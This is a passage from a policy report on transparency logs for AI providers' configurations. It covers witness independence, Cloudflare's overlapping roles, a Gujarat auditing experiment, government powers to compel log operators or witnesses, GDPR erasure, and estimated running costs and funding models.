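The four-group policy for the hospital shows how easily a link between groups can go unnoticed. It requires three of the four groups, so it withstands one dishonest organisation, but anything that corrupts two groups defeats it. The ArmoredWitness devices and IPng Networks' witnesses have different owners, hosts and staff, but both use software from Google's TrustFabric team. A flaw that let an attacker take over one might well work on the other and so defeat the policy.

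Witnesses are less likely to share a mistake if they run different software, and writing that software need not take much work because a witness does very little. Trail of Bits wrote its auditor for Signal from scratch instead of using the program Signal publishes, so a mistake in Signal's program would probably not recur in the same place in Trail of Bits's.

Two witnesses with the same owner or shared staff should count as one, because a single instruction can make both collude. Customers can't realistically treat every shared host or program as equally serious, because a few companies own most of the world's cloud computing, but they can make sure that no single host or program covers enough groups to defeat the rule. They will have to rely partly on the operators' own statements, as Google does with certificate logs, so the statements should cover all six points and operators should renew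 them when anything changes.

### Cloudflare's many roles

One company, Cloudflare, already fills several of the roles that a configuration log would need. It runs certificate logs for the web, keeps the log for WhatsApp's AI service and audits Signal's log. *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, by Meunier and Galicer, describes two more jobs it does for WhatsApp. Since 2022 it has held hashes of WhatsApp's website code, which a browser extension compares with the code running in the user's browser. It also checks WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys, signing each new version and verifying that the change from the last one was legitimate.

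| What Cloudflare vouches for | Whose agreement a deception would also need |
|---|---|
| The code of WhatsApp's website | WhatsApp's |
| WhatsApp's directory of keys | WhatsApp's |
| The software and prompts of WhatsApp's AI service | Meta's |
| Signal's directory of keys | Signal's and Trail of Bits' |
| Web certificates | A certificate authority's and at least one other log operator's |

The first three rows are checks on the same messaging service, but all depend on Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and Cloudflare, so those two companies could together defeat all three. Signal's arrangement is stronger because its app also requires a signature from Trail of Bits. If Cloudflare already has another role in a log, adding its signature does not add a new party.

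The roles also share infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*, Cloudflare audits Signal with the same infrastructure it has used for WhatsApp since September 2024. In the design that Meunier and Galicer describe, Cloudflare can use a single key to sign for several customers' logs, which it tells apart by namespace. Anyone who stole that key could sign for all of them. The program runs on Cloudflare's own servers, so no separate hosting company has to be trusted, but it verifies updates with a library that Meta wrote. If a bug in the library let through an improper change to the directory, Cloudflare could approve the change in good faith.

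An honest auditor can still fail if it is overloaded. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi (two Cloudflare employees and one from WhatsApp), describes incidents in which new versions of WhatsApp's key directory stopped progressing until Cloudflare resumed signing. WhatsApp was supposed to publish a version every 30 seconds. When it didn't, updates piled up and the proofs grew to six times their usual size, more than Cloudflare had provisioned for. The speakers said that neither company's system had been corrupted.

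Few organisations audit key directories. The directories are new, so expertise is scarce, and existing systems use incompatible designs. Auditing a directory for billions of people also takes considerable computing power. A configuration log avoids this last problem, since a witness would have to check perhaps ten short proofs a day for each provider. Universities, hospital associations or consumer groups should therefore be able to take part, provided they can run a server reliably.

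There are good reasons to choose Cloudflare anyway. It has experience with these systems, and so many customers rely on its honesty that it stands to lose more than it would gain by helping one provider cheat. A small witness that serves only Fernhill has less to lose. But if Cloudflare failed, Meta could not quickly replace it, because phones running WhatsApp accept only Cloudflare's signature for the AI service.

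Cloudflare would therefore be a sensible witness for Fernhill, as long as the hospital counted it as one party and could do without it. The count should also consider less obvious roles, because Cloudflare could affect several parts of the arrangement if Fernhill served its API through Cloudflare or another witness kept its key on Cloudflare's servers.

Meta can also choose someone else to keep its log. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes the operator as "currently Cloudflare". There is no sign that Meta has used this to pressure Cloudflare, but an outside operator that Meta can replace has a reason to accommodate Meta.

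### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of that reason. Since 1996 the state has required any plant that may pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its emissions and reports to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report.

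Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 under the old system and randomly placed 233 under a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
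3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched those of the colleges earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

3ie, which helped to pay for the study, describes it as the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation.

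Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their figures for soot and other particles were especially suspicious, with 73% of plants reported at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Repeat measurements put only 19% of plants in that range and found that 59% exceeded the limit. Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of the work, so some auditors had probably never taken the samples.

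The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants where it was assigned at random. This makes it unlikely that the drop came just from better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group six months after the last audits. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

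Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself, but this comparison was not randomized. The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

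These results apply most directly to the auditors who open Fernhill's commitments. They must judge whether a prompt or a filter is what Fernhill says it is, and a firm that wants to be hired again can judge generously. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, just as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Illinois also sensibly requires auditors to have expertise, but Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards too.

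Witnesses have fewer ways to do favours. A witness can't give a partly favourable answer, because a proof is either valid or not, and if it signs two conflicting histories, anyone who sees both signatures can prove it. But a paid witness may be tempted to say nothing when Fernhill sends it a conflicting checkpoint. If Fernhill's customers write the trust policy themselves, Fernhill loses much of its power over witnesses, no matter who pays them.

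Random assignment would be harder to copy. Duflo and colleagues had 42 auditing firms to draw on in the first year, while very few organisations can inspect a frontier AI company. Choosing randomly between two firms that both hope to sell Fernhill other services would not make either independent. Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on violations, and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Honest reports would change Fernhill's behaviour less if nobody could punish it for a false entry. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries.

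Repeat checks, however, should work better for configuration logs than for chimneys. Smoke changes from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the boiler, but a second auditor who opens the same commitment gets the same text the first one read. If a regulator or an industry body sent a random fifth of the opened entries to another firm without warning, neither Fernhill nor the first auditor could blame a difference on a later change to the prompt.

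## Which governments can compel the operator or the witnesses?

Two witnesses with different owners, hosts and staff can still receive the same order from the same government. A government might want to read the prompts behind Fernhill's log, keep its involvement secret, have someone sign a false or second history, or shut the log down. Which of these it can achieve depends on who receives the order.

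| Recipient | Hand over contents | Stay silent | Sign something false | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | Weights, prompts and filters | Customers may see a new hash, but not who demanded the change | A false entry works at once; a second history still needs witnesses | No new configuration enters the log |
| Log operator | Entries, most of them public, and records of who looked them up | It cannot warn anyone about the other orders | It can sign a second history, but customers reject one without cosignatures | New entries wait; saved proofs stay valid |
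| Witness | The latest checkpoint of each log, and its own signing key | It cannot report a conflicting checkpoint | Its signature helps only if enough others sign too | Nothing happens unless too few witnesses remain |
| Escrow agent | Every text it can read | Fernhill may not learn that anyone read its prompts | It can issue a receipt for a deposit it never got | Auditors cannot open entries |

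A witness has almost nothing to disclose except its signing key. A government with a copy of that key could sign as the witness without the witness knowing.

Fernhill is the most useful target for compulsion because its government could order it to install a slanted prompt and log a false hash without any witness noticing.

### Orders to hand over contents

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 (text on govinfo) requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored outside the United States. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's challenge to a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and the court then dismissed the case as moot.

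Storing Fernhill's deposits in Zurich therefore offers little protection if an American company controls the server. It is unclear whether an escrow agent counts as one of these providers, but a court can also subpoena documents from an ordinary company.

Using a foreign escrow agent exposes the deposits to a second government. Suppose Fernhill is American and deposits its prompts with a firm in London. The US government can still demand Fernhill's own copy, and the British government can demand the agent's. If Fernhill encrypts the deposits so that two of three auditors in different countries must combine their keys to read them, a government that can compel only one auditor cannot decrypt them.

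The CLOUD Act's disclosure duty covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data. It does not mention signing anything.

### Orders to stay silent

The dispute between Apple and the British government shows how long a government can refuse to acknowledge an order. Part 9 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company and its staff need the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

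In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice. That month Apple withdrew UK access to Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts iCloud data so that even Apple can't read it. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes an August 2025 tribunal document in which the notice's obligations applied to iCloud users worldwide. The document relied on "assumed facts", which allowed the judges to discuss the notice in public without confirming that it existed.

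The same month, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Britain then issued a second notice. Henrys, in *Apple launches new legal challenge*, cites a Financial Times report that the second notice did not apply to US users. Apple challenged that notice in July 2026.

The Home Secretary argued that even confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this argument on 19 November 2026 and confirmed, 21 months after the first press report, that Apple had received a notice. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027.

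The duty of silence also applied across a border. Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote in a letter that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and the Vice President but barred it from discussing the details with Congress. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quote the letter in their judgment.

If Fernhill received a secret order to change a prompt and logged the change truthfully, its customers would see a new hash but no explanation. They would at least know the date of the change and could test fern-3 for differences.

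British law also gives Fernhill a reason to appoint witnesses early. A company that asks the minister to review a notice does not have to comply during the review, but it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help. If it started requiring outside cosignatures then, it might break this rule.

### Orders to sign

There is no well-documented public case of a government forcing a log operator or witness to sign a second history. This is only slightly reassuring, because such an order would probably be secret.

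The closest public case is the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. On 16 February, the FBI invoked the All Writs Act of 1789 to demand that Apple create, and in effect sign, software to help get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone, so no appeal court ruled on whether a government can compel a signature.

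Many computer scientists signed an Electronic Frontier Foundation brief supporting Apple. Freedom to Tinker's *Apple/FBI* (2016) presents the issue as one of free speech against compelled signing. This argument may be stronger for a witness than it was for Apple, because a cosignature states that the witness has checked a checkpoint against the earlier ones. An order to cosign a second history would therefore require the witness to lie. But no American court has settled the question for transparency logs.

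A government might try to avoid the question by demanding the signing key. Ford (2016), in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, recalls that the US government demanded the master keys of Lavabit, an encrypted email service, while investigating Edward Snowden. A hardware module that never releases its key would make that demand harder to meet, but Ford points out that the government could order the owner to use the module.

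A witness could defend itself better with a device like Möller's prototype for log operators, which signs only when given a valid consistency proof, whoever is asking. If a government ordered the witness to sign a second history, it could truthfully answer that it was unable to. The government could order it to buy a different device, but that device would have a new key, which customers' trust policies would not accept.

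Britain's broadest power is the national security notice. With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can use one to require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security and proportionate. The Act treats the required conduct as lawful for all purposes. That wording might allow a notice to require a false cosignature from a witness, though whether a witness would count as a telecommunications operator is untested.

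These notices can go only to operators in the UK. Technical capability notices can go to companies abroad, but they can impose only the kinds of obligation that the government has set out in regulations. British courts can enforce them abroad only if they concern interception or communications data. The UK government therefore has less power to compel a witness in Stockholm than one in Manchester.

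Australian law covers a wide range of companies, including any that provides an electronic service with one or more users in Australia and any that develops or updates software for such a service. An agency could therefore approach the developers of a witness's software as well as the witness's operator. It can ask them to install software, modify a service or conceal a covert operation, among other things.

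But the concealment power does not extend to false or misleading statements or dishonest conduct. A witness could reasonably argue that a cosignature on a second history is a false statement. The agency might answer that it was relying on its power to have the service modified. There is no well-known judgment on this question.

Australian agencies can also request help that a company is free to refuse. A company that agrees is protected from civil liability for helping, so a deceived hospital might be unable to sue a witness that cooperated. Customers should therefore ask a witness whether it would refuse such a request.

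### Ford's case for witnesses in many countries

Bryan Ford, one of the inventors of CoSi, published his argument in March 2016, while Apple and the FBI were still in court. He worried that governments might go back to making such demands in secret after the public fight ended. A phone accepts any update with Apple's signature, so a government needs to coerce only Apple.

Ford's remedy was for phones to also require signatures from a threshold number of witnesses in different jurisdictions. He suggested rival software companies, civil liberties groups, large customers and foreign governments. The FBI's special software would then have two ways to reach a phone:

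1. Apple submits it to the witnesses under the normal version number, say 11.2.1. They notice that two different programs have the same number.
2. Apple gives it a number of its own, such as 11.2.1.1. The witnesses notice a signed program that hardly anyone has received.

Either way, security researchers learn that the program exists. To avoid this, the government would have to secretly coerce enough witnesses, including some outside its territory.

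Gossip, unlike cosignatures, would fail here because the FBI had the phone and could keep it offline after installing the program. The program could also switch gossip off.

Ford also thought that certificate logs were too easy to coerce. An attacker needed the help of one certificate authority and two logs, and Ford thought the US government could get it because many of each were American. This has improved less than one might expect. At least four of the eight log operators that Acer thanked in 2025 are American (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google and Let's Encrypt), and Chrome's policy requires logs from different operators but not from different countries.

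Ford concedes that witnesses may not recognise a backdoor, and that Apple could hide one in the update everyone gets. His witnesses would at least see each program, but Fernhill's customers would also need a monitor to notice a log entry that a government had secretly ordered.

### How far a border protects a witness

The country where a witness is based is often a poor guide to who can give it orders. Suppose the hospital requires cosignatures from four of these five invented witnesses:

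| Witness's country | Parent company | Where the key is | Governments with some hold on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | None | Its own hardware | Sweden |
| Switzerland | American | Its own hardware | Switzerland, US |
| UK | None | An American cloud | UK, US |
| Brazil | None | An American cloud | Brazil, US |
| US | None | Its own hardware | US |

The witnesses are in five countries, but the US government has some power over four of the witnesses, and three corrupt ones are enough to defeat the rule. The American parent could instruct its Swiss subsidiary, or an American court might find that the parent controls the subsidiary's data. The cloud company could perhaps copy the keys from its machines' memory, although a court would have to decide whether a customer's key is data the company controls.

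The British and Brazilian witnesses can solve most of this by moving their keys to hardware on their own premises. The US could then compel only two witnesses, too few to create a second history.

All three witnesses in Sigsum's production policy are Swedish, so even if their parent company sold two of them, the Swedish government could still give orders to all three.

It is harder to say whether allied governments should count as separate. The US has agreements with Britain and Australia that let each side's authorities demand data directly from companies in the other's territory. The agreements cover data, not signatures, but intelligence agencies that already work together could presumably ask one another for more.

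The Apple dispute is evidence both for and against treating allied governments as one. American officials publicly opposed Britain's order, which suggests that Britain could not have counted on their help to carry it out secretly. But in October 2025, after the second notice, the Financial Times quoted two senior British figures as saying that the United States was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand. Perhaps an ally objects only while its own citizens are affected.

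A cautious hospital would count the US, Britain and Australia as one government. It could also include a witness in a country on poor terms with Fernhill's home government. That witness would be unlikely to help with a deception, though its own government might, out of spite, order it to withhold signatures.

### Orders to stop

A government needs less power to stop a log than to forge it. In the example above, the US can still compel two of the five witnesses after the other two move their keys. If it orders both to stop, only three remain, and the hospital's software will reject every new entry. The software would still accept new entries after such an order if its policy required cosignatures from five of seven witnesses, with no more than two under any one government.

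Sanctions can have this effect without any order aimed at the log. In 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of users in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. If the US put an AI provider on a sanctions list, American witnesses, log operators and escrow agents would probably have to stop serving it. The provider's customers elsewhere would lose part of their check on it while it was under heavy political pressure.

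A witness can also choose to close, as Lavabit did in August 2013 during its fight over the keys. Closing instead of signing a second history protects customers from being deceived, but a witness under a secrecy order can't tell them why it closed. Customers should therefore have replacements ready and ask questions when several witnesses disappear at once.

### Entries that the law wants deleted

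Governments also make legitimate demands that an append-only log cannot meet. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. Suppose filter 8 contains a list of people about whom fern-3 has produced false claims, and blocks answers that name them. A woman on the list asks Fernhill to erase her name.

If the log entry contained the list, the operator could delete the text and keep the leaf hash, but mirrors in other countries would still have copies of the text. Someone who knew the rest of the entry could also use the leaf hash to confirm a guess at a deleted name.

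Logging only a commitment, c, avoids most of this. Fernhill and any escrow agent can then erase the list by destroying their copies of it and of the random value, r. Without r, nobody can feasibly test a guess at the list against c.

Even unlimited computing power would not settle which list was the real one. If the hash function behaves randomly, there are 2^256 possible values of r and equally many possible hashes, so for any wrong list the chance that at least one r produces c is

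```
1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256)  ≈  1 − 1/e  ≈  63%
```

A huge number of false lists would therefore fit c as well as the true one. The tree is unchanged, and the mirrors have nothing to delete.

It is less certain that this satisfies EU law. While Fernhill still has r, it can connect c with the woman, so c is probably personal data in Fernhill's hands. It may not be personal data for a mirror that has never had r. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data with the identifying details removed are not necessarily personal data for every holder. France's data protection authority wrote in 2018 that destroying the secret value behind a commitment on a blockchain comes close to erasure, but it did not say that the two are always equivalent.

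The GDPR also lets a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. A law that required configuration logs and set how long providers must keep the contents would give Fernhill firmer grounds for refusing a request than a voluntary log does. Fernhill can avoid some requests by signing entries with a company key, so no engineer's name appears in them.

Trade secrets and security flaws are more often a reason to delay disclosure than to delete information. Fernhill can log a commitment at once and open it after fixing the flaw, much as Apple and Meta hold back software for up to 90 days. The entry's date still reveals something, since an unscheduled filter change on a Sunday suggests an emergency. Fernhill could hide this by also logging routine changes at odd hours.

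A dishonest provider could also use deletion duties as an excuse to destroy evidence. Fernhill could, for example, delete the prompt that steered fern-3 away from a scandal and claim that the prompt contained somebody's name. Fernhill should therefore commit to lists of names separately from the rest of a filter or prompt, so that erasing a name destroys no other evidence. It should also log each deletion, with its date and legal basis. The escrow agent should check the deletion request itself before destroying its copy.

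## What does each arrangement cost, and who pays?

Certificate logs offer the best evidence of what a log costs to run, but the published figures differ almost a hundredfold. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, spent nearly a million dollars a year on its older logs, while Geomys runs a log of a newer design for $10,000.

### What certificate logs cost

Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put Let's Encrypt's annual cloud costs for the older logs at "approaching seven figures". He attributed the cost mainly to the relational database that held the entries. Each half-year log took up 7 to 10 terabytes. A log of this design looks up the answer to every request, so it needs large servers with fast disks and plenty of memory. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it.

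MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the figure. MerkleMap, a company that keeps its own database of every logged certificate, calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service costs $27,600 a year at the published rate. It thinks servers and extra copies would bring the total to $200,000 at most, and that only charges for data leaving Amazon's network could explain the rest of the figure. Aas does not mention such charges. MerkleMap also objects that Amazon sells the file storage suited to the new design and sponsors Let's Encrypt at a level that starts at $500,000.

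Aas gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the bill was for bandwidth, or whether Let's Encrypt paid the full price. But MerkleMap attacks him for blaming storage, when he blamed the whole database, including its servers. MerkleMap's estimate also doesn't mention a test log. Porada's *How Let's Encrypt Runs CT Logs* says that Let's Encrypt originally ran a second, equivalent log for testing, under the same load as the real one. MerkleMap is also in an open dispute with Filippo Valsorda, who designed the newer type of log.

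The newer, static design doesn't use the database. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files, each with up to 256 hashes or entries, and readers download the files and compute the proofs themselves. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda gives the $10,000 figure for his own firm, Geomys. It covers hardware, data centre space and bandwidth, but he doesn't list wages.

| What a static certificate log needs | Valsorda's figures |
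|---|---|
| Storage in use, June 2026 | 314 GiB after compression |
| Outgoing bandwidth, June 2026 | 400 to 800 megabits per second |
| Uptime target | 99% over three months |
| Staff | Probably one person in business hours, plus a second named contact |
| Commitment | At least three years |

The computing load is modest. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* in April that Geomys's Tuscolo log used two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory. Let's Encrypt expects that its own static logs may cost more than Geomys's, but far less than its old ones.

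The uptime target leaves room for short outages, but losing data is much more serious. An operator can't safely restore a log from last night's backup, because the restored log would lack the entries accepted since then. The operator therefore has to pay for redundant drives and memory that corrects flipped bits.

### How small would an AI configuration log be?

Suppose that 100 providers each change their configuration ten times a day and share one log. If each entry takes 128 bytes, as in Sigsum, a year's entries take up

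```
1,000 × 365 × 128 bytes  =  46,720,000 bytes  ≈  47 MB
```

This is an estimate, since nobody has counted how often providers change their configurations. The tree's hashes would add about 23 megabytes. Readable entries like Fernhill's, at a generous kilobyte each, would take 365 megabytes, which still fits easily on a phone.

The largest half-year certificate log so far has 1.93 billion entries. The AI log would gain 182,500 in the same time, or about one for every 10,000 in the certificate log. Bandwidth would also be trivial. If 1,000 organisations each downloaded every 128-byte entry once, the log would send 47 gigabytes in a year, an average of about 12 kilobits per second.

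MerkleMap's technical complaint about static logs is that users can't look up an entry's proof from its hash. This also matters less at this size, because a customer of an AI log could download every entry and search them.

Even a small charity could afford the servers, so equipment is a poor reason to prefer one operator to another. The remaining costs are for staff, keys, storing the content that was hashed, and reading the entries.

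### What the people cost

Operators, escrow agents and auditors rarely publish their prices, so the following figures are rough estimates. They assume a day's work costs $1,000 for an engineer or a reader and $2,000 for an outside auditor.

A log operator might need two days of an engineer's time a month for updates, monitoring and enquiries, which comes to $24,000 a year. Another $2,000 should cover two small servers and hardware for the signing key. Sigsum documents how to keep log and witness keys in YubiHSMs, which are small plug-in hardware modules. The device costs little compared with the staff time needed to set it up, store a spare safely and practise what to do if it breaks.

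Those two days a month don't include anyone being on call at night. A certificate authority can wait until morning for a log to be repaired because it has other logs to use. If Fernhill has only one log, an outage could delay an urgent safety fix. Round-the-clock on-call staff would probably cost more than paying a second operator another $26,000.

A witness needs even less. Geomys runs its staging witness in the same process as its staging certificate logs, so it spends almost nothing on additional hardware. Möller describes a witness on the Tillitis TKey, a small USB device that gives each program 128 KiB of permanent storage. That is enough for about 1,800 logs if the witness keeps 72 bytes per log (a 32-byte identifier, a 32-byte root hash and an 8-byte size).

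An independent witness might therefore spend $500 a year on a small rented server and its share of the cost of a key device, plus $6,000 on six days of an engineer's time. The total is $6,500 a year per witness, or $32,500 for five.

An escrow agent that issues receipts has to be as reliable as a log operator, because customers reject entries without a receipt. Its costs should therefore be similar, about $26,000 a year, as long as it stores only prompts and filter rules. At 100 kilobytes each, a year's deposits from all 100 providers would take up 36.5 gigabytes, which would cost about $50 a year to store even at the database rate MerkleMap quotes.

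The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up a terabyte. If Fernhill deposited twelve such versions a year, they would take up about 250,000 times as much space as the whole industry's log entries. Storing them would cost at most about $16,600 a year at the same database rate, and less in ordinary file storage. Guarding them against thieves would cost much more. Fernhill already has to guard its weights, which is another reason to leave them with Fernhill and log only a commitment.

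Reading the entries costs the most. If one person can read 200 entries a day, reading all 365,000 takes 1,825 working days and costs $1.8 million a year, about twice what Let's Encrypt paid for its old logs. Software could probably dismiss most routine entries. If it dismissed nine in ten of all entries, reading the rest would take about 183 working days.

Auditors then have to open commitments. If each deposit takes half a day to open, read and compare with evidence from the servers, checking 60 would cost $60,000 per provider. That would give auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one bad deposit if 5% are bad. If only 1% are bad, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance, at a cost of $300,000.

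| Task | Equipment | Days of work | Estimated cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the log | $2,000 | 24 | $26,000 |
| Run one witness | $500 | 6 | $6,500 |
| Hold prompts and filters in escrow | $2,000 | 24 | $26,000 |
| Monitor the entries, with software's help | $500 | 183 | $183,500 |
| Open 60 deposits from one provider | None | 30 | $60,000 |

The shared costs of one operator, five witnesses, one escrow agent and one monitor come to an estimated $268,000 a year, or $2,680 for each of the 100 providers. Auditing adds more than twenty times as much per provider. Even if these estimates are several times too low, the shared costs would be a small fraction of the Consolidated Audit Trail's $188 million.

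A log costs about the same whether the provider, an independent operator or a regulator runs it, though a provider might save some money by using engineers it already employs. Anyone trying to cut costs will be tempted to spend less on readers and auditors, who are the only people likely to notice a false entry.

### Who pays now

Donations and companies' general budgets support most of the existing system. Geomys runs its certificate log for free. Its income comes from companies such as Tailscale and Sentry, which pay it to maintain open-source software and for access to its experts. Let's Encrypt paid for the development of Sunlight, the software Geomys's log uses. One of the three operators at IPng Networks contributes his own server.

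When Let's Encrypt started its first log, Amazon and Sectigo covered a significant part of the cost. Sectigo issues certificates and so needs logs to accept them. Most certificate logs belong to companies whose business likewise depends on having enough working logs, which is a more reliable reason to pay than goodwill.

Google has a similar interest because it makes a browser. It pays for its own logs and for the team that runs its witnesses, though volunteers host the ArmoredWitness devices. Mullvad pays for the development of Sigsum.

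Cloudflare keeps the log for WhatsApp's AI service under a direct contract with Meta, and neither company appears to have published the terms. Outsiders therefore don't know how much Meta pays, how much notice either side must give, or who would keep the old entries if the contract ended.

AI providers could rely on the same mixture of donors at first, because an existing witness can add a hundred logs at almost no cost. Donations are a weaker basis for monitoring, because few volunteers will read hundreds of routine entries a week for ten years, and donors that sell computing to AI companies may not want to pay someone to look for their customers' mistakes.

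### What happens when an operator leaves

Let's Encrypt gave about six months' notice before shutting down its older logs. In August 2025 Aas announced that the logs would stop accepting entries on 30 November and go offline on 28 February 2026. He had already changed the dates once, so that browsers would fully trust the replacement logs before the old ones closed. In *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, McPherrin (2025) confirmed in December that the replacements were usable and said Let's Encrypt was looking into archiving the old logs in the static format.

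Certificate logs are easy to close because certificates expire. Operators split the logs by expiry date and can switch off each part once browsers no longer need it. In January, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the shutdown of the parts for certificates that had expired in 2025. However, a participant in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that uncoordinated shutdowns could eventually leave monitors unable to find certificates that browsers still trust.

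Configuration entries don't expire in this way. A patient who sues the hospital in 2031 might need to know which filter fern-3 used in September 2026. Valsorda's minimum commitment of three years would be too short, and the arrangement needs a plan for the log to outlive its operator:

1. The operator stops accepting entries and signs a final checkpoint.
2. The witnesses cosign it, and at least two mirrors confirm that they hold every entry.
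3. A new operator starts a log whose first entry contains the old log's final checkpoint and cosignatures.
4. Customers' software accepts new entries only from the new log, but continues to accept old proofs.
5. The old operator destroys its signing key.

Transferring the log would be cheap because ten years of 128-byte entries and their hashes would take up only about 700 megabytes. The departing operator could hand it over on a memory stick, and if the operator suddenly went bankrupt, a mirror could supply the same files. Moving an escrow agent's deposits is harder because the new agent would see the secrets too, and Fernhill would have to agree to that or the original contract would have to require it.

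When a witness leaves, nothing needs to be transferred, but customers lose one possible cosignature on new entries and need a new trust policy. If a donor supports several witnesses and withdraws that support from all of them at once, too few witnesses may remain for a quorum.

### A levy or a contract

Under a direct contract, Fernhill pays the operator, the witnesses and perhaps the auditors. It can start next month without a new law, and it can pay for what it needs, such as a night shift. But it can also stop paying, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that auditors report less honestly when the companies they audit also choose and pay them. Paying for three years up front would limit that pressure, as would a clause letting the operator keep publishing old entries after the contract ends.

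Under a levy, every provider pays and someone else distributes the money. New York will soon have a small one under its RAISE Act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large AI developers will have to file a statement identifying themselves and, unless their shares are widely traded, their owners. Each will pay a proportionate share of what the state's Department of Financial Services spends administering these duties, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A similar levy could fund configuration logs, which this one does not cover.

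The EU has more experience with levies. Under the Digital Services Act, large online platforms pay the European Commission an annual fee to cover their supervision. The fee depends on a service's average monthly users and on whether the company made a profit or a loss, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is about forty times the estimated shared costs of a configuration log for 100 providers.

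Meta and TikTok both sued over their 2023 fees, claiming that the Commission's method of counting users made the fees disproportionate. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The companies still owed a fee. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges left the decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the method.

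A levy for configuration logs should therefore use a formula that is hard to dispute. Charging by the number of entries would be simple, but Fernhill could then pay less by combining several changes into one entry or leaving some out. If the charge were based on profit, a very large AI company could pay little while it was making losses. A flat fee would work for the log, the witnesses, the escrow agent and the monitor, because at roughly $2,700 a year it is too small to be worth a lawsuit. It would be less fair for audits, which take longer at a provider with dozens of models. Larger providers should pay more for those, perhaps according to revenue.

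Whoever distributes the levy gains influence over the operators and witnesses. A minister who wanted entry d4 removed could threaten to cut off the operator's money. Fixed multi-year payments would weaken this threat. A few witnesses could also decline the money, since a university or hospital association could probably cover $6,500 a year from its own budget.
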